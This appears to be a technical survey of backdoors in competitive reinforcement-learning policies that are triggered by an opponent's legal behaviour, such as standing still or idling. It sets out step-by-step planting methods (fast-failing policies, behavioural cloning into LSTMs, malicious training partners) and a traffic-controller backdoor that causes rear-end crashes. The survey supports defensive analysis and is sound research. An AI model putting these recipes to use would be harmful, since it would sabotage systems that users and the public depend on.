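# Backdoors triggered by an opponent's ordinary behaviour in competitive reinforcement learning

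## Two-player games, trained policies and hidden triggers

A backdoor makes a game-playing program play normally until a certain event, the trigger, occurs, and then behave as an attacker trained it to. In competitive games, the trigger can be ordinary behaviour by the opponent. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, a simulated humanoid robot that plays a running-and-blocking game called You Shall Not Pass. Against a normal opponent, the humanoid won 49.9% of its matches, compared with 49.5% for one trained without the backdoor. When the opponent began the match by standing still, the backdoored humanoid's win rate fell to 17.0%. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same attack with a humanoid that falls over as soon as its opponent performs the trigger.

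Standing still breaks no rule, and nobody tampered with the humanoid's inputs during the match. Together, these facts make the backdoor hard to check for, and a model of how two trained players affect each other helps explain why.

### The two-player Markov game

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The trained program is a *policy*, a function (here always a neural network) that maps what a player observes to what it does. The usual model for two such players is the two-player Markov game. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) defines this game by a set of states *S*, two action sets *A*₁ and *A*₂, a transition function *T* and two reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂. A state describes the whole world at one moment, for instance the position and velocity of both bodies. At every time step both players act, and *T* gives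 the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the pair of actions. Each reward function then gives its player a number, which may depend on the old state, both actions and the new state.

A player's *return* is the sum of its rewards over a match, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards usually count for less. Training aims to increase the return, but papers on these games mostly report the *win rate*, the share of matches the policy wins. When ties are possible, a trigger can lower both the win rate and the loss rate, so counting only losses can make it look helpful to the policy. In Run to Goal with humanoids, another of Wang and colleagues' games, the trigger cut the policy's wins from 47.1% to 9.9% and its losses from 52.2% to 20.8%, as ties rose from under 1% to 69.3%.

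Now suppose player 2 follows a fixed policy π₂. Player 1 no longer faces a game in the strategic sense. It faces a single-player problem with the transition function

*T*₁(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁) = Σ π₂(*a*₂ | *s*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂),

where the sum runs over player 2's actions *a*₂ (with continuous actions it becomes an integral). The opponent has disappeared into the dynamics, next to gravity and friction. Player 1's policy has no separate input for "what the opponent just did". It gets its next observation, and the opponent's action shows up there or nowhere. In the robot games that observation includes the opponent's relative position and joint angles, as Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, specified when they created them. An opponent that stands still therefore reaches the policy as a run of numbers that barely change.

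Gleave and colleagues showed how strongly an opponent can affect a policy through this channel. They trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one fixed policy by exploiting weaknesses nobody planted. In the game You Shall Not Pass, it won 86% of matches against a well-trained runner without ever standing up. They then replaced the runner's readings of the opponent's position with constant values typical of the start of a match, and the otherwise unchanged runner won 99%. So the adversary had been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking its path.

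The reduction also works in the other direction, which is the one a checker uses. When the policy under test is fixed, its opponent faces a single-player problem whose dynamics include that policy and any backdoor in it. Looking for a trigger then means looking for actions that earn reward in this environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that the dynamics are unknown even to someone who knows the game's rules perfectly, since the embedded policy is a black box, so the searcher has to learn by playing. Fixing the policy is realistic because developers in safety-critical work normally validate a model and then freeze it.

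### Memory

The formula above lets the fixed policy depend only on the current state. Many policies also remember. The usual device is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries a vector of numbers called the cell state from one time step to the next. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, give the standard update:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ.

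Here *g*ₜ is candidate new content, computed from the current input and the network's previous output, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate *f*ₜ and the input gate *i*ₜ take values between 0 and 1, and an output gate controls how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives. If an entry's forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate stays near 0 after a number is written there, the number will persist for a long time, so a brief trigger can affect the network's behaviour long after the trigger ends.

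Yang and colleagues showed this with an agent that crosses a grid full of holes and observes only the 3×3 squares around itself. They rewarded it for reaching one corner normally, and a different corner once a coloured patch had appeared. In one demonstration, the patch was visible only at step 12, and the agent headed for the second corner from then on. Over 350 runs, they found entries of the network's cell state that shifted when the patch appeared and stayed shifted. An agent trained without the backdoor had no such entries. When the researchers overwrote these entries by hand, the agent changed its destination but still avoided holes as well as before, so these few entries seem to control which goal it pursues.

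The memory fades over time. Wang and colleagues put its useful length at hundreds of steps, so they designed their humanoid to fail quickly once triggered. An LSTM is not required for this kind of backdoor. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Atari Boxing policies that was triggered by four consecutive steps of inaction. An LSTM policy responded to 91.3% of trigger attempts. A convolutional network, whose only memory was the ten most recent frames in its input, could still see all four idle steps and responded to 35.0%.

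Memory also complicates the reduction to one player, because the state has to include whatever the policy remembers. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Plan2Cleanse* by splitting the states into normal and triggered ones, so that the policy remains a function of the state. A checker who saves a match midway and restores only the positions of the bodies may lose the triggered condition, so the save file also has to include the policy's memory.

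### Backdoor, trigger and response

With that split, a backdoored policy is easy to write down:

π(*s*) = π_fail(*s*) if triggered, and π_win(*s*) otherwise.

The *trigger* is the event or sequence of events that moves the policy from the lower case to the upper one, and the *response* is how the policy behaves in the upper case. The response need not be a collapse; in Pong, Liu and colleagues chose four steps of doing nothing. The delivered program contains no explicit "if" that switches between the two cases, because the attacker trains a single network to imitate both.

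*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) defines a backdoor more precisely, using three conditions. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy should earn about the same expected reward as a benign policy, meaning one trained without a backdoor. With the trigger, the backdoored policy should earn far less. The benign policy should earn about the same with and without the trigger. This last condition distinguishes a planted reaction from an event that would lower any policy's reward.

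For the humanoid that falls when its opponent stands still, Wang and colleagues do not report how a normal player fares against the same behaviour. Their benign figures come from matches between two normal players. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, a lifeless opponent that exerted no control won less than 1% of matches against honestly trained policies in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. Those were not the humanoids Wang and colleagues used, but the result is decent evidence that passivity alone does not beat a normal player in those games. In a penalty shootout from the same family of games, however, lifeless and random opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

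*TrojDRL* is also the standard example of an older kind of trigger, the *patch trigger*. The attacker writes it directly into the observation, and it would never appear in the normal game. Kiourti and colleagues trained policies on six Atari games and painted a 3×3 block of pixels in the upper left corner of some training frames. In those frames, the policy received a reward of +1 for taking the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other action. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to implant the backdoor. The policies played well normally but badly when the block was present.

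An *opponent trigger* consists only of legal actions by the other player, so an attacker can activate it just by playing the game. A patch trigger requires some way of altering what the policy observes during play. An opponent trigger is also in-distribution. For example, an opponent who stands still produces observations that can occur in the unmodified game. By contrast, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove guarantees for attacks that alter observations by assuming that triggered states never coincide with normal ones, though they note that attacks can still work in practice if the overlap is rare.

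An opponent trigger can also run for many steps, whereas Chen and colleagues treat a patch as the special case of a trigger one step long. Guo and colleagues stress that the defender does not know the opponent trigger's length. In the robot games, each step is a choice from a continuous range of joint movements, so the space of possible triggers grows very quickly with length.

### The games

Nearly all the experiments use a handful of games. Bansal and colleagues' robot games run in a physics simulator and use two kinds of body. The *ant* has four legs and eight powered joints, and the *humanoid* has two legs and seventeen powered joints. The Atari games come from *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Black, Terry and Santos, 2020), which extended a popular collection of single-player Atari games to several players. The Farama Foundation documents the current versions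 on its *Pong*, *Boxing* and *Surround* pages.

| Game | Players | Winning and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Two ants or two humanoids, face to face | The first to reach the goal on the far side gets +1,000 and the other −1,000. If neither arrives, both get −1,000. |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner and a blocker, both humanoids | The runner wins by reaching the line behind the blocker. Otherwise the blocker wins, with full reward only if it is still standing. |
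| Sumo | Two ants or two humanoids in a ring | A player wins by knocking the other down or pushing it out. A draw costs both players 1,000. |
| Pong | Two paddles | Getting the ball past the opponent earns +1 and costs the opponent 1. Failing to serve within two seconds also costs 1. |
| Boxing | Two boxers, about 1,200 steps | A long jab earns 1 point, a close punch 2 and a knockout 100. The opponent loses the same amount. |
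| Surround | Two players who leave walls behind them | Running into a wall costs 1 and gives the opponent 1. |

Sumo win rates from Wang and colleagues and from Gleave and colleagues are not comparable because the two papers use different rules. In Wang and colleagues' version, the match is a tie if a player falls before its opponent has touched it. A humanoid that collapsed at the start would therefore spoil the attack, so Wang and colleagues delayed the trigger until about 60 steps into the match. Gleave and colleagues dropped the touching requirement.

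In the Atari games, both players receive the same screen image and each submits an action at every step. "Do nothing" is one of the listed actions, so idling for four steps is valid play. Liu and colleagues rank the games by how closely the players' actions depend on each other. Pong is lowest, since a player can do well without attending to the opponent's actions, followed by Surround and then Boxing, where success depends heavily on them. The results only loosely fit the natural expectation that a policy is easier to trigger through its opponent's behaviour if it must watch the opponent closely to play well. The LSTM policies in Boxing and Surround responded far more often than those in Pong, but Boxing's convolutional policies were no more responsive than Pong's.

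### The checker's position

The person checking the policy got it from someone else. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who either pays a developer to train it or downloads it already trained. This user can read the program and would notice a suspicious branch, but cannot find a backdoor by reading the network's parameters. Chen and colleagues assume less access. Their checker cannot see the parameters or the training data, and can only give the policy situations and record what it does. They also assume the checker has a simulator and can play as many matches in it as the budget allows, which is reasonable for robots and vehicles because developers test those in simulation anyway. Guo and colleagues' checker also controls the policy and the environment and knows nothing about the training, although their repair method requires changing the weights. None of these checkers knows whether the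 policy has a trigger, what it is, or how long it lasts.

The checker must decide whether some legal sequence of opponent actions makes this policy play much worse than a benign policy would in the same situation. If so, the checker must decide whether to reject the policy, repair it, or run it under supervision.

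## How a supplier can train a policy to lose on cue

A supplier who runs the whole training process can insert a backdoor most easily, because the user receives only the finished network. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker in this position when they designed BACKDOORL. Liu and colleagues have since objected that the leading backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning assume "unrealistically permissive" access to a policy's parameters, observations or rewards. That objection is fair if the attacker is an outsider, but a developer who trains the policy for a customer already has all of that access.

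### Triggers made of traffic

*Stop-and-Go* (Yue Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) built triggers out of the ordinary movements of the driver in front, a year before Lun Wang and colleagues published BACKDOORL. The target was the controller of a self-driving car that eases congestion. When people drive around a crowded ring road, small differences in speed grow until the traffic keeps stopping and starting, and a single well-controlled car can smooth this out. The researchers simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre track. The controller set the self-driving car's acceleration using that car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

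Each trigger was a particular combination of the self-driving car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which an attacker could bring about by driving the car ahead. In what the researchers call an insurance attack, the self-driving car is moving at about 4.0 m/s and the car ahead at about 2.0 m/s, with a gap of about 2.4 metres. A normal controller would brake in that situation, but the backdoored one accelerates into the attacker's car. In many countries, the driver behind is blamed for such a collision.

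Yue Wang and colleagues planted this reaction by collecting 80,000 observations paired with the benign controller's chosen actions, adding 800 trigger observations paired with harmful actions, and retraining the controller on the mixture. In one test, the attacker slowed to about 2.2 m/s for a second, and the backdoored car accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit it. The benign controller braked at 2.98 m/s² in the same situation and avoided the crash, so the planted reaction caused the collision. The attack worked from all 20 random starting arrangements tested. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, almost the same as the benign controller's 469.2.

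The readings in that test were near the centre of the trigger region but did not match it exactly, so the attacker does not have to drive perfectly. A different trigger, with the cars about 12 metres apart, made the self-driving car brake hard and then speed up, and stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds later. The crash attack also worked on a two-lane track, and it still worked when the researchers penalised large network weights during training as a check for overfitting.

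The triggers were chosen to resemble normal traffic. The resemblance was measured by Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. By this measure, 99% of normal readings lay within a distance of 27.0. The centre of the congestion trigger lay at 15.5, and that of the crash trigger at 8.8. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two existing methods that look for poisoned data in a network's internal activity, also failed to separate the trigger samples from the normal ones.

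The controller in *Stop-and-Go* drives one of the cars, and its braking slows everyone behind it. Wang and colleagues therefore understate the attack when they say the controller does not interact with the other vehicles and describe it as a strengthened version of earlier attacks on observations. The attack is simpler than BACKDOORL in one respect, because its controller needs no memory. Once the crash trigger begins, the gap only shrinks, so every new observation until the collision is itself a trigger. In BACKDOORL, the opponent performs the trigger briefly and then plays normally, so the policy has to keep losing after the trigger is no longer visible.

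### Training a policy to fail quickly

The policy has to lose soon after the trigger appears. The LSTM's memory of the trigger fades, so a policy that takes too long to lose may start playing well again before the match ends.

The simplest way to lose would be to do nothing. In some games that is slow. In Run to Goal, a motionless ant blocks the lane, and its opponent has to spend time walking around it. An ant that wanted to lose quickly would first step aside. Wang and colleagues did not want to design such behaviour by hand for every game, so they adapted the method that Gleave and colleagues had used to train adversarial policies. They held the opponent's policy fixed, which turns the match into a single-player problem, and trained the losing player to maximise

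Σ γᵗ (*c* − *R*₁(*s*⁽ᵗ⁾, *a*₁⁽ᵗ⁾, *s*⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)), with *c* < 0.

The minus sign in front of *R*₁ reverses the game's reward, so the player gains points for whatever would normally lose them. The constant *c* is a small penalty for every step of the match. Together, the two terms favour losing quickly. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Training usually took 40 to 60 rounds to converge.

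In all four games, the resulting *fast-failing policy* lost sooner than a policy that did nothing. In Run to Goal with humanoids, it failed after 53.6 steps on average, compared with 109.9 for the inactive policy. The averages were 40.2 and 60.9 in Sumo, and 63.0 and 71.7 in You Shall Not Pass. Ants took much longer to lose, averaging 223.5 steps with the fast-failing policy and 265.8 with the inactive one. Even the shorter time is uncomfortably close to the limit of the LSTM's memory.

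Guo and colleagues later rebuilt the attack, and their results suggest that the extra training needed to make a policy fail fast is worthwhile. Versions that responded to the trigger by standing still or moving at random failed less often than the fast-failing version, in at most 39.4% of matches with ants and 75.9% with humanoids. In another experiment, they trained policies to fail more gradually to evade the team's own detector. These policies took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and the attack became more than 19.6% less effective. In three of the four games, the trigger then had little effect. However, the gradual policies also gave up less reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

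### From a hard-coded switch to one network

The supplier now has both halves of the backdoored policy, π_win and π_fail. Wang and colleagues first joined them with a hard-coded switch. The resulting program behaves exactly as the attacker wants, but a customer who read the code would discover the backdoor from the branch and the variable that records whether the trigger has occurred. The supplier therefore uses this program only to produce training data.

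The hard-coded player plays many matches against an opponent that performs the trigger with some probability and otherwise tries to win. The switch can read a flag inside the opponent's program, so it always detects the start of the trigger. The supplier records what the hard-coded player observes and does at each step, but leaves out the flag. The recordings show competent play in matches without the trigger and, in the rest, a player that observes the trigger and then loses.

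A fresh LSTM then learns to copy these recordings through *behavioural cloning*, which is supervised learning applied to actions. Training minimises

Σᵢ Σₜ ℓ(π(*s*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾), *a*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾),

where *s*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ and *a*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ are the observation and recorded action at step *t* of match *i*, and ℓ measures how far the network's own action is from the recorded one. Nothing in this formula refers to a trigger, or even to winning and losing. But the recordings will contain similar observations paired with opposite actions, depending on what the opponent did some steps earlier. A network without memory could only settle on a compromise between the two. An LSTM can reduce its error further by storing a trace of the trigger, which is what the attacker needs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the networks had learned the backdoor reliably after around 150 passes through the recordings.

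The published formula for the opponent that performs the trigger could mislead anyone rebuilding the attack. As printed, it has the opponent follow the failing policy for most of the trigger instead of performing trigger actions. It also resets the flag as soon as the trigger ends, which would switch the hard-coded player back to winning. The surrounding text describes a more sensible sequence, in which the player observes the trigger, activates the backdoor and then fails.

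The customer receives a single LSTM, with no separate branch or flag for the backdoor. The use of an LSTM is only weak evidence of a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues, who first trained players for these games, used LSTMs in Sumo and simpler networks without memory in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass. An LSTM is therefore slightly more elaborate than a running game requires, but many honest developers would choose one.

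### Results in the four games

Wang and colleagues tested the finished policies in four games, with 1,000 matches for each. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of matches won, tied and lost, in that order. The benign figures come from matches between two normal policies.

| Game | Benign policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Change in wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0 / 3.0 / 46.0 | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 | −26.1 points |
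| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4 / 1.4 / 51.2 | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 | −37.2 points |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 / 0.0 / 50.5 | 49.9 / 0.0 / 50.1 | 17.0 / 0.0 / 83.0 | −32.9 points |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 35.5 / 34.4 / 30.1 | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 | −17.2 points |

Over 1,000 matches, chance typically moves a win rate by about 1.6 percentage points or less, so all four drops are too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the win rate "drops by 17% to 37%". Those figures are percentage points. As a share of the policy's wins, the trigger removed between 52% and 79%.

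The relative figures also give a rough idea of how often the trigger worked. If it works either fully or not at all, and a triggered policy never wins, its success rate would be about 52% for the ants, 61% in Sumo, 66% in You Shall Not Pass and 79% for the humanoids in Run to Goal. This also assumes that standing still does not itself help the opponent, which Wang and colleagues did not test against a benign policy. The ants' rate is the lowest, which is consistent with the slowest failure giving the memory the most time to fade, but four games are too few to establish a pattern.

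Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raised the policy's loss rate by 4% to 33%, which is true of three games. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the loss rate fell by 31.4 points because most of the triggered matches ended in ties. They argue that the extra ties should count against the policy because its wins fell and its losses rose, but its losses did not rise in this game.

A better reason to count those ties as failures is that Bansal and colleagues' scoring penalises each player as much for a tie in Run to Goal as for a loss. If Wang and colleagues kept that scoring, the backdoored humanoid's average final reward fell from −58 to −802 when its opponent performed the trigger. Performing the trigger also hurt the opponent, whose win rate fell from 52.2% to 20.8% and whose average final reward fell from +44 to −584. The backdoor was therefore effective sabotage, but an attacker who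 wanted to win this game would have done better to play normally.

The same scoring may explain how this happened. The fast-failing policy learned from the reversed reward, which gives a tie the same score as a loss that takes equally long and includes no specific reward for letting the opponent through. Wang and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

In Sumo, the backdoored policy won only 28.1% of its matches before anyone performed the trigger, compared with 35.5% for the benign policy. That gap is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of comparable performance. Most of the missing wins became ties. A customer with a good benign policy for comparison might notice the weakness, but poor training would look much the same. The trigger raised the policy's loss rate by only 4.7 percentage points.

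Guo and colleagues also had trouble with Sumo. Their backdoored humanoids often failed when the opponent did anything unlike normal play, including the near-random movements of an untrained player. They suspect that the policy had overfitted to normal opponents because it had to keep beating them. If so, the Sumo backdoor is mostly a general weakness against unfamiliar behaviour, and the trigger is one example of such behaviour. When they tried to plant the backdoor in Sumo with ants, which Wang and colleagues had not included, the policy mostly stood still and the matches ended in ties. Wang and colleagues told them that this was because ants are so stable.

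### Trigger length and the share of poisoned games

Wang and colleagues varied how long the opponent performed the trigger. These are the backdoored policy's win rates, again over 1,000 matches:

| Game | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 40.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 11.2% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
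| You Shall Not Pass | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 15.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

The paper's text says that a longer trigger generally gives a higher win rate. This makes more sense if it refers to the opponent, since the table shows the backdoored policy generally winning less often as the trigger gets longer. The opponent's win rate, calculated from the wins and ties, rose from 56.1% with a five-step trigger to 94.3% with a hundred-step one against the ant, and from 2.8% to 36.8% in Sumo. Run to Goal with humanoids is an exception even on this reading, since the opponent won at most 14.5% of matches at any trigger length.

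When the trigger lasted 30 steps or more, the backdoored humanoids in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass never won. An opponent that wastes 30 steps should be easier to beat, especially in a race, so the lack of wins is hard to explain without a planted reaction. But a long trigger is easier to notice. In a sample of 500 games, the backdoored policy's matches mostly lasted 60 to 70 steps (presumably with humanoids, given how slowly the ants fail). An opponent that stood still for 30 steps would be idle for nearly half of such a match.

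The other setting is the poisoning rate, the share of the recorded games that contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested this only in Run to Goal with ants. As the rate rose from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%, the triggered policy's win rate fell from 44.2% to 40.7%, 32.6% and 26.0%, and its loss rate rose from 52.5% to 70.6%. These poisoning rates are large next to the tiny share of training states that Kiourti and colleagues altered to plant a patch trigger, although a share of states and a share of games are not directly comparable. A supplier who produces all of the training data can use rates this high. Wang and colleagues say that a higher rate also makes the attack less stealthy, but they don't report untriggered win rates at the different poisoning rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

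They do not state which trigger length and poisoning rate they used for their main results. Guo and colleagues give the default as a 25-step trigger with 20% probability. The length is plausible for the ants, whose win rate of 23.8% in triggered matches in the main results falls between the rates for 10 and 30 steps. The probability fits less well if it means the poisoning rate, because the ants still won 40.7% of triggered matches at a rate of 20%, and even at 40% they won slightly more than in the main results. Someone who builds a backdoored policy to test a detector should therefore measure how strongly the policy responds to the trigger rather than assume that the default settings will reproduce the published figures.

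The trigger length that works best during play can differ from the length used in training. Guo and colleagues report that for ants trained on 25-step triggers, the most effective trigger lasted 40 steps.

### Why the opponent stands still

Wang and colleagues used standing still as the trigger in all four games, which they describe as a compromise between two requirements. The trigger should not look strange to a human observer, which rules out conspicuous movements. It also has to differ enough from normal opponents' behaviour for the network to learn to tell them apart. Otherwise, the policy would start losing ordinary matches. Standing still meets both requirements fairly well, because a pause doesn't look like an attack and trained opponents in these games are nearly always moving.

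A rare trigger also makes the backdoor harder to remove. Normal matches hardly ever contain the trigger, so further training on them does little to change the network's response to it. This is how Wang and colleagues explain why such training weakened the backdoor without removing it.

They write that the trigger was imperceptible to the human eye in every experiment, but they describe no test in which people watched the matches. They also call the trigger a minute perturbation, a phrase that suits a slight change to an image better than a humanoid that stops moving for part of a short match. A spectator would probably notice the pause but not find it suspicious.

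Other trigger actions worked about as well as standing still, and some worked better. When the trigger was a shift to the left, the ant won 22.9% of its matches, close to the 23.8% for standing still. When it was a bent left arm, the humanoid in You Shall Not Pass won none, compared with 17.0% for standing still. Both actions also lowered the Sumo humanoid's win rate, from 10.9% in the main results to 6.0% for the shift and 3.7% for the arm, with ties in more than 85% of matches. Wang and colleagues evidently chose standing still because it was inconspicuous, even though it was somewhat less effective.

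The supplier can also choose trigger actions that have no simple description. For their own experiments, Guo and colleagues trained 50 backdoored policies for each game and type of body, and gave each policy a different, randomly chosen sequence of trigger actions. Testing whether a policy collapses against a motionless opponent therefore checks for only one of a great many possible triggers.

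## How a reaction can be planted by a training partner

A developer who trains a policy in-house avoids the risk of a dishonest supplier, but the policy still needs an opponent. Training a good one takes time, so the developer may download one or use one that comes with the game environment. Liu and colleagues showed that such an opponent can plant a backdoor just by playing, an attack they call the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB).

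The attacker in SCAB needs far less access than the supplier in BACKDOORL, who builds the policy directly. The malicious training partner sees only its own observations and affects the learner only through legal moves, as an honest partner would. It never reads or changes the learner's rewards, observations or network weights, and the developer runs an unmodified learning algorithm.

### How the partner teaches the reaction

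The attacker prepares three components before releasing the partner. One is a competent policy for normal play, which the attacker picks from a tournament between ten policies. Another is a policy that loses as quickly as possible from any position. The attacker trains this losing policy against stand-in opponents that try not to score, so it learns to give points away even when the opponent avoids them. In Pong the losing policy avoids the ball, in Surround it steers into the nearest wall, and in Boxing it moves its head into the opponent's fist.

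The last component is a detector, a small network that infers the learner's most recent action from changes in what the partner observes. For example, if the learner's paddle has risen over the last few frames, the learner must have moved up. The detector was right more than 99.5% of the time in all three games.

During training, the partner switches between four states:

1. Winning: the partner plays normally. At random moments, it moves on to triggering.
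2. Triggering: the partner performs the trigger, which is four consecutive steps of doing nothing in the main experiments.
3. Observing: the partner plays normally again while the detector compares the learner's next actions with the response the attacker wants. At the first mismatch, the partner goes back to winning.
4. Rewarding: if the learner completes the response, the partner switches to the losing policy. Once its losses pass a preset threshold, it goes back to winning.

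The response was four idle steps in Boxing and Surround, and four consecutive moves down in Pong.

The main experiments used a trigger injection probability of 3%, which Liu and colleagues describe as poisoning 3% of the training experience. In their pseudo-code, however, the partner has a 3% chance of starting the trigger at every step of normal play. Since each trigger lasts four steps, trigger steps would fill about a tenth of the training, and the partner would spend further time losing on purpose.

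### Why an ordinary learner picks up the habit

Many reinforcement learning algorithms judge an action by its *action value*, the return the learner can expect after taking it:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ *r*ₜ₊ₖ₊₁ | *s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a* ].

Liu and colleagues tested two algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates each action's value, *Q*, directly and chooses the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes an action more likely if its value is above the average for that state. Both algorithms count rewards that arrive many steps later towards an action's value, so the partner can raise that value by playing badly after the agent takes the action.

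Suppose the partner in a boxing match has just performed the trigger. If the learner stands idle for four steps, it loses *C* in expected return compared with fighting on, but the partner then gives away points worth *G*. Those points start to arrive about four steps later, so idling is better roughly when γ⁴*G* > *C*. Without the trigger, the learner loses *C* by idling and gains nothing. A learner that maximises its return should therefore idle after the trigger and fight the rest of the time.

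The reaction is a good way to play against this particular partner, so the algorithm is working correctly when it reinforces it. The reaction becomes a weakness when a later opponent performs the trigger and then keeps trying to win.

The learner first has to produce the response by accident. A player choosing at random among Pong's three effective moves would produce a given four-step sequence about once in 81 attempts. Longer responses should be harder to learn, and the results in Surround are consistent with this. When the response grew from four idle steps to eight, the LSTM policy's success rate fell from 83.2% to 67.4%. Lengthening the trigger instead raised the rate slightly, to 86.5%.

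Another experiment supports the idea that the learner has to be rewarded for giving something up. Liu and colleagues trained an extra network to choose when the partner should perform the trigger during training. The learner responded to more than 80% of triggers in training, but to only 12.4% to 26.2% in tests on Pong. When the triggers in training were timed randomly, it responded to 31.4% to 48.0% in tests. The network had selected moments when the learner gave up nothing by responding, so the learner never learned to respond when doing so required a sacrifice.

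### How often the reaction worked

Liu and colleagues tested each combination of game, algorithm and network over 1,000 matches. They measured the trigger success rate by having the opponent perform the trigger at random moments, and the damage by having a small network choose the moments that would help the opponent most. The *trigger proportion* is the share of time steps the opponent spends on trigger actions. All the policies below had trained with 3% injection.

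| Game, algorithm and network | Trigger success rate | Return at 0% trigger proportion | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, PPO, convolutional | 34.4% | 15.3 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Pong, PPO, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Pong, DQN, convolutional | 31.4% | 13.0 | 11.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Pong, DQN, LSTM | 39.0% | 14.0 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
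| Boxing, PPO, convolutional | 35.0% | 87.6 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, PPO, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 75.1 | 67.9 | 30.7 | 13.1 |
| Boxing, DQN, convolutional | 33.8% | 78.3 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 | 56.2 |
| Boxing, DQN, LSTM | 86.5% | 80.5 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 40.6 | 27.4 |
| Surround, PPO, convolutional | 67.3% | 8.9 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Surround, PPO, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
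| Surround, DQN, convolutional | 53.4% | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Surround, DQN, LSTM | 84.4% | 9.3 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. At a trigger proportion of 30%, the LSTM policies lost 61% to 92% of their return, while the convolutional ones lost 28% to 44%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the LSTM's better handling of long-term dependencies. They may be right, but the convolutional networks' input also covered the whole trigger and response, so a lack of memory can't easily explain the gap.

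The abstract's figures, over 90% of triggered actions and an 80% fall in return, are best cases. The median response rate across the twelve combinations is about 51%, and only the LSTM policy trained with PPO in Boxing responded to more than 90% of triggers. That policy lost 84% of its return when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, but only 18% when the opponent spent 10%. Every policy in the table still had a positive average return, which in these games means it outscored its opponent.

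Unlike Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also tested the trigger, idling, on a benign convolutional policy that had learned Pong against an honest partner. As the trigger proportion rose from 0% to 30%, this policy's average return went from 18.9 to 19.4. The attacked policy's return fell from 15.3 to 9.4 under the same conditions, so idling alone does not explain the drop.

The control covers returns but not responses, so it's unclear how often a normal Pong policy would have moved down four times in a row anyway. That matters when the success rate is only 34.4%. There is less doubt in Surround, where the LSTM policy produced four idle steps 0.7% of the time in normal play and 83.2% of the time after the trigger. A second control, also in Surround, is harder to interpret. The paper labels its figures as the idling player's returns and says that idling lowers them, but they rise very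 slightly, from 9.63 to 9.72. They would make more sense as the normal opponent's returns.

### What the attack costs the learner

Liu and colleagues say that the attack leaves no visible mark on training. Their own figures show that this depends on how often the partner injects the trigger. These are the results for the convolutional policy trained with PPO in Pong:

| Injection probability | Trigger success rate | Return without the trigger | Return at 30% trigger proportion |
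|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | not applicable | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| 1% | 33.4% | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 2% | 34.7% | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 3% | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| 4% | 51.3% | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| 5% | 55.4% | 12.2 | 10.5 |

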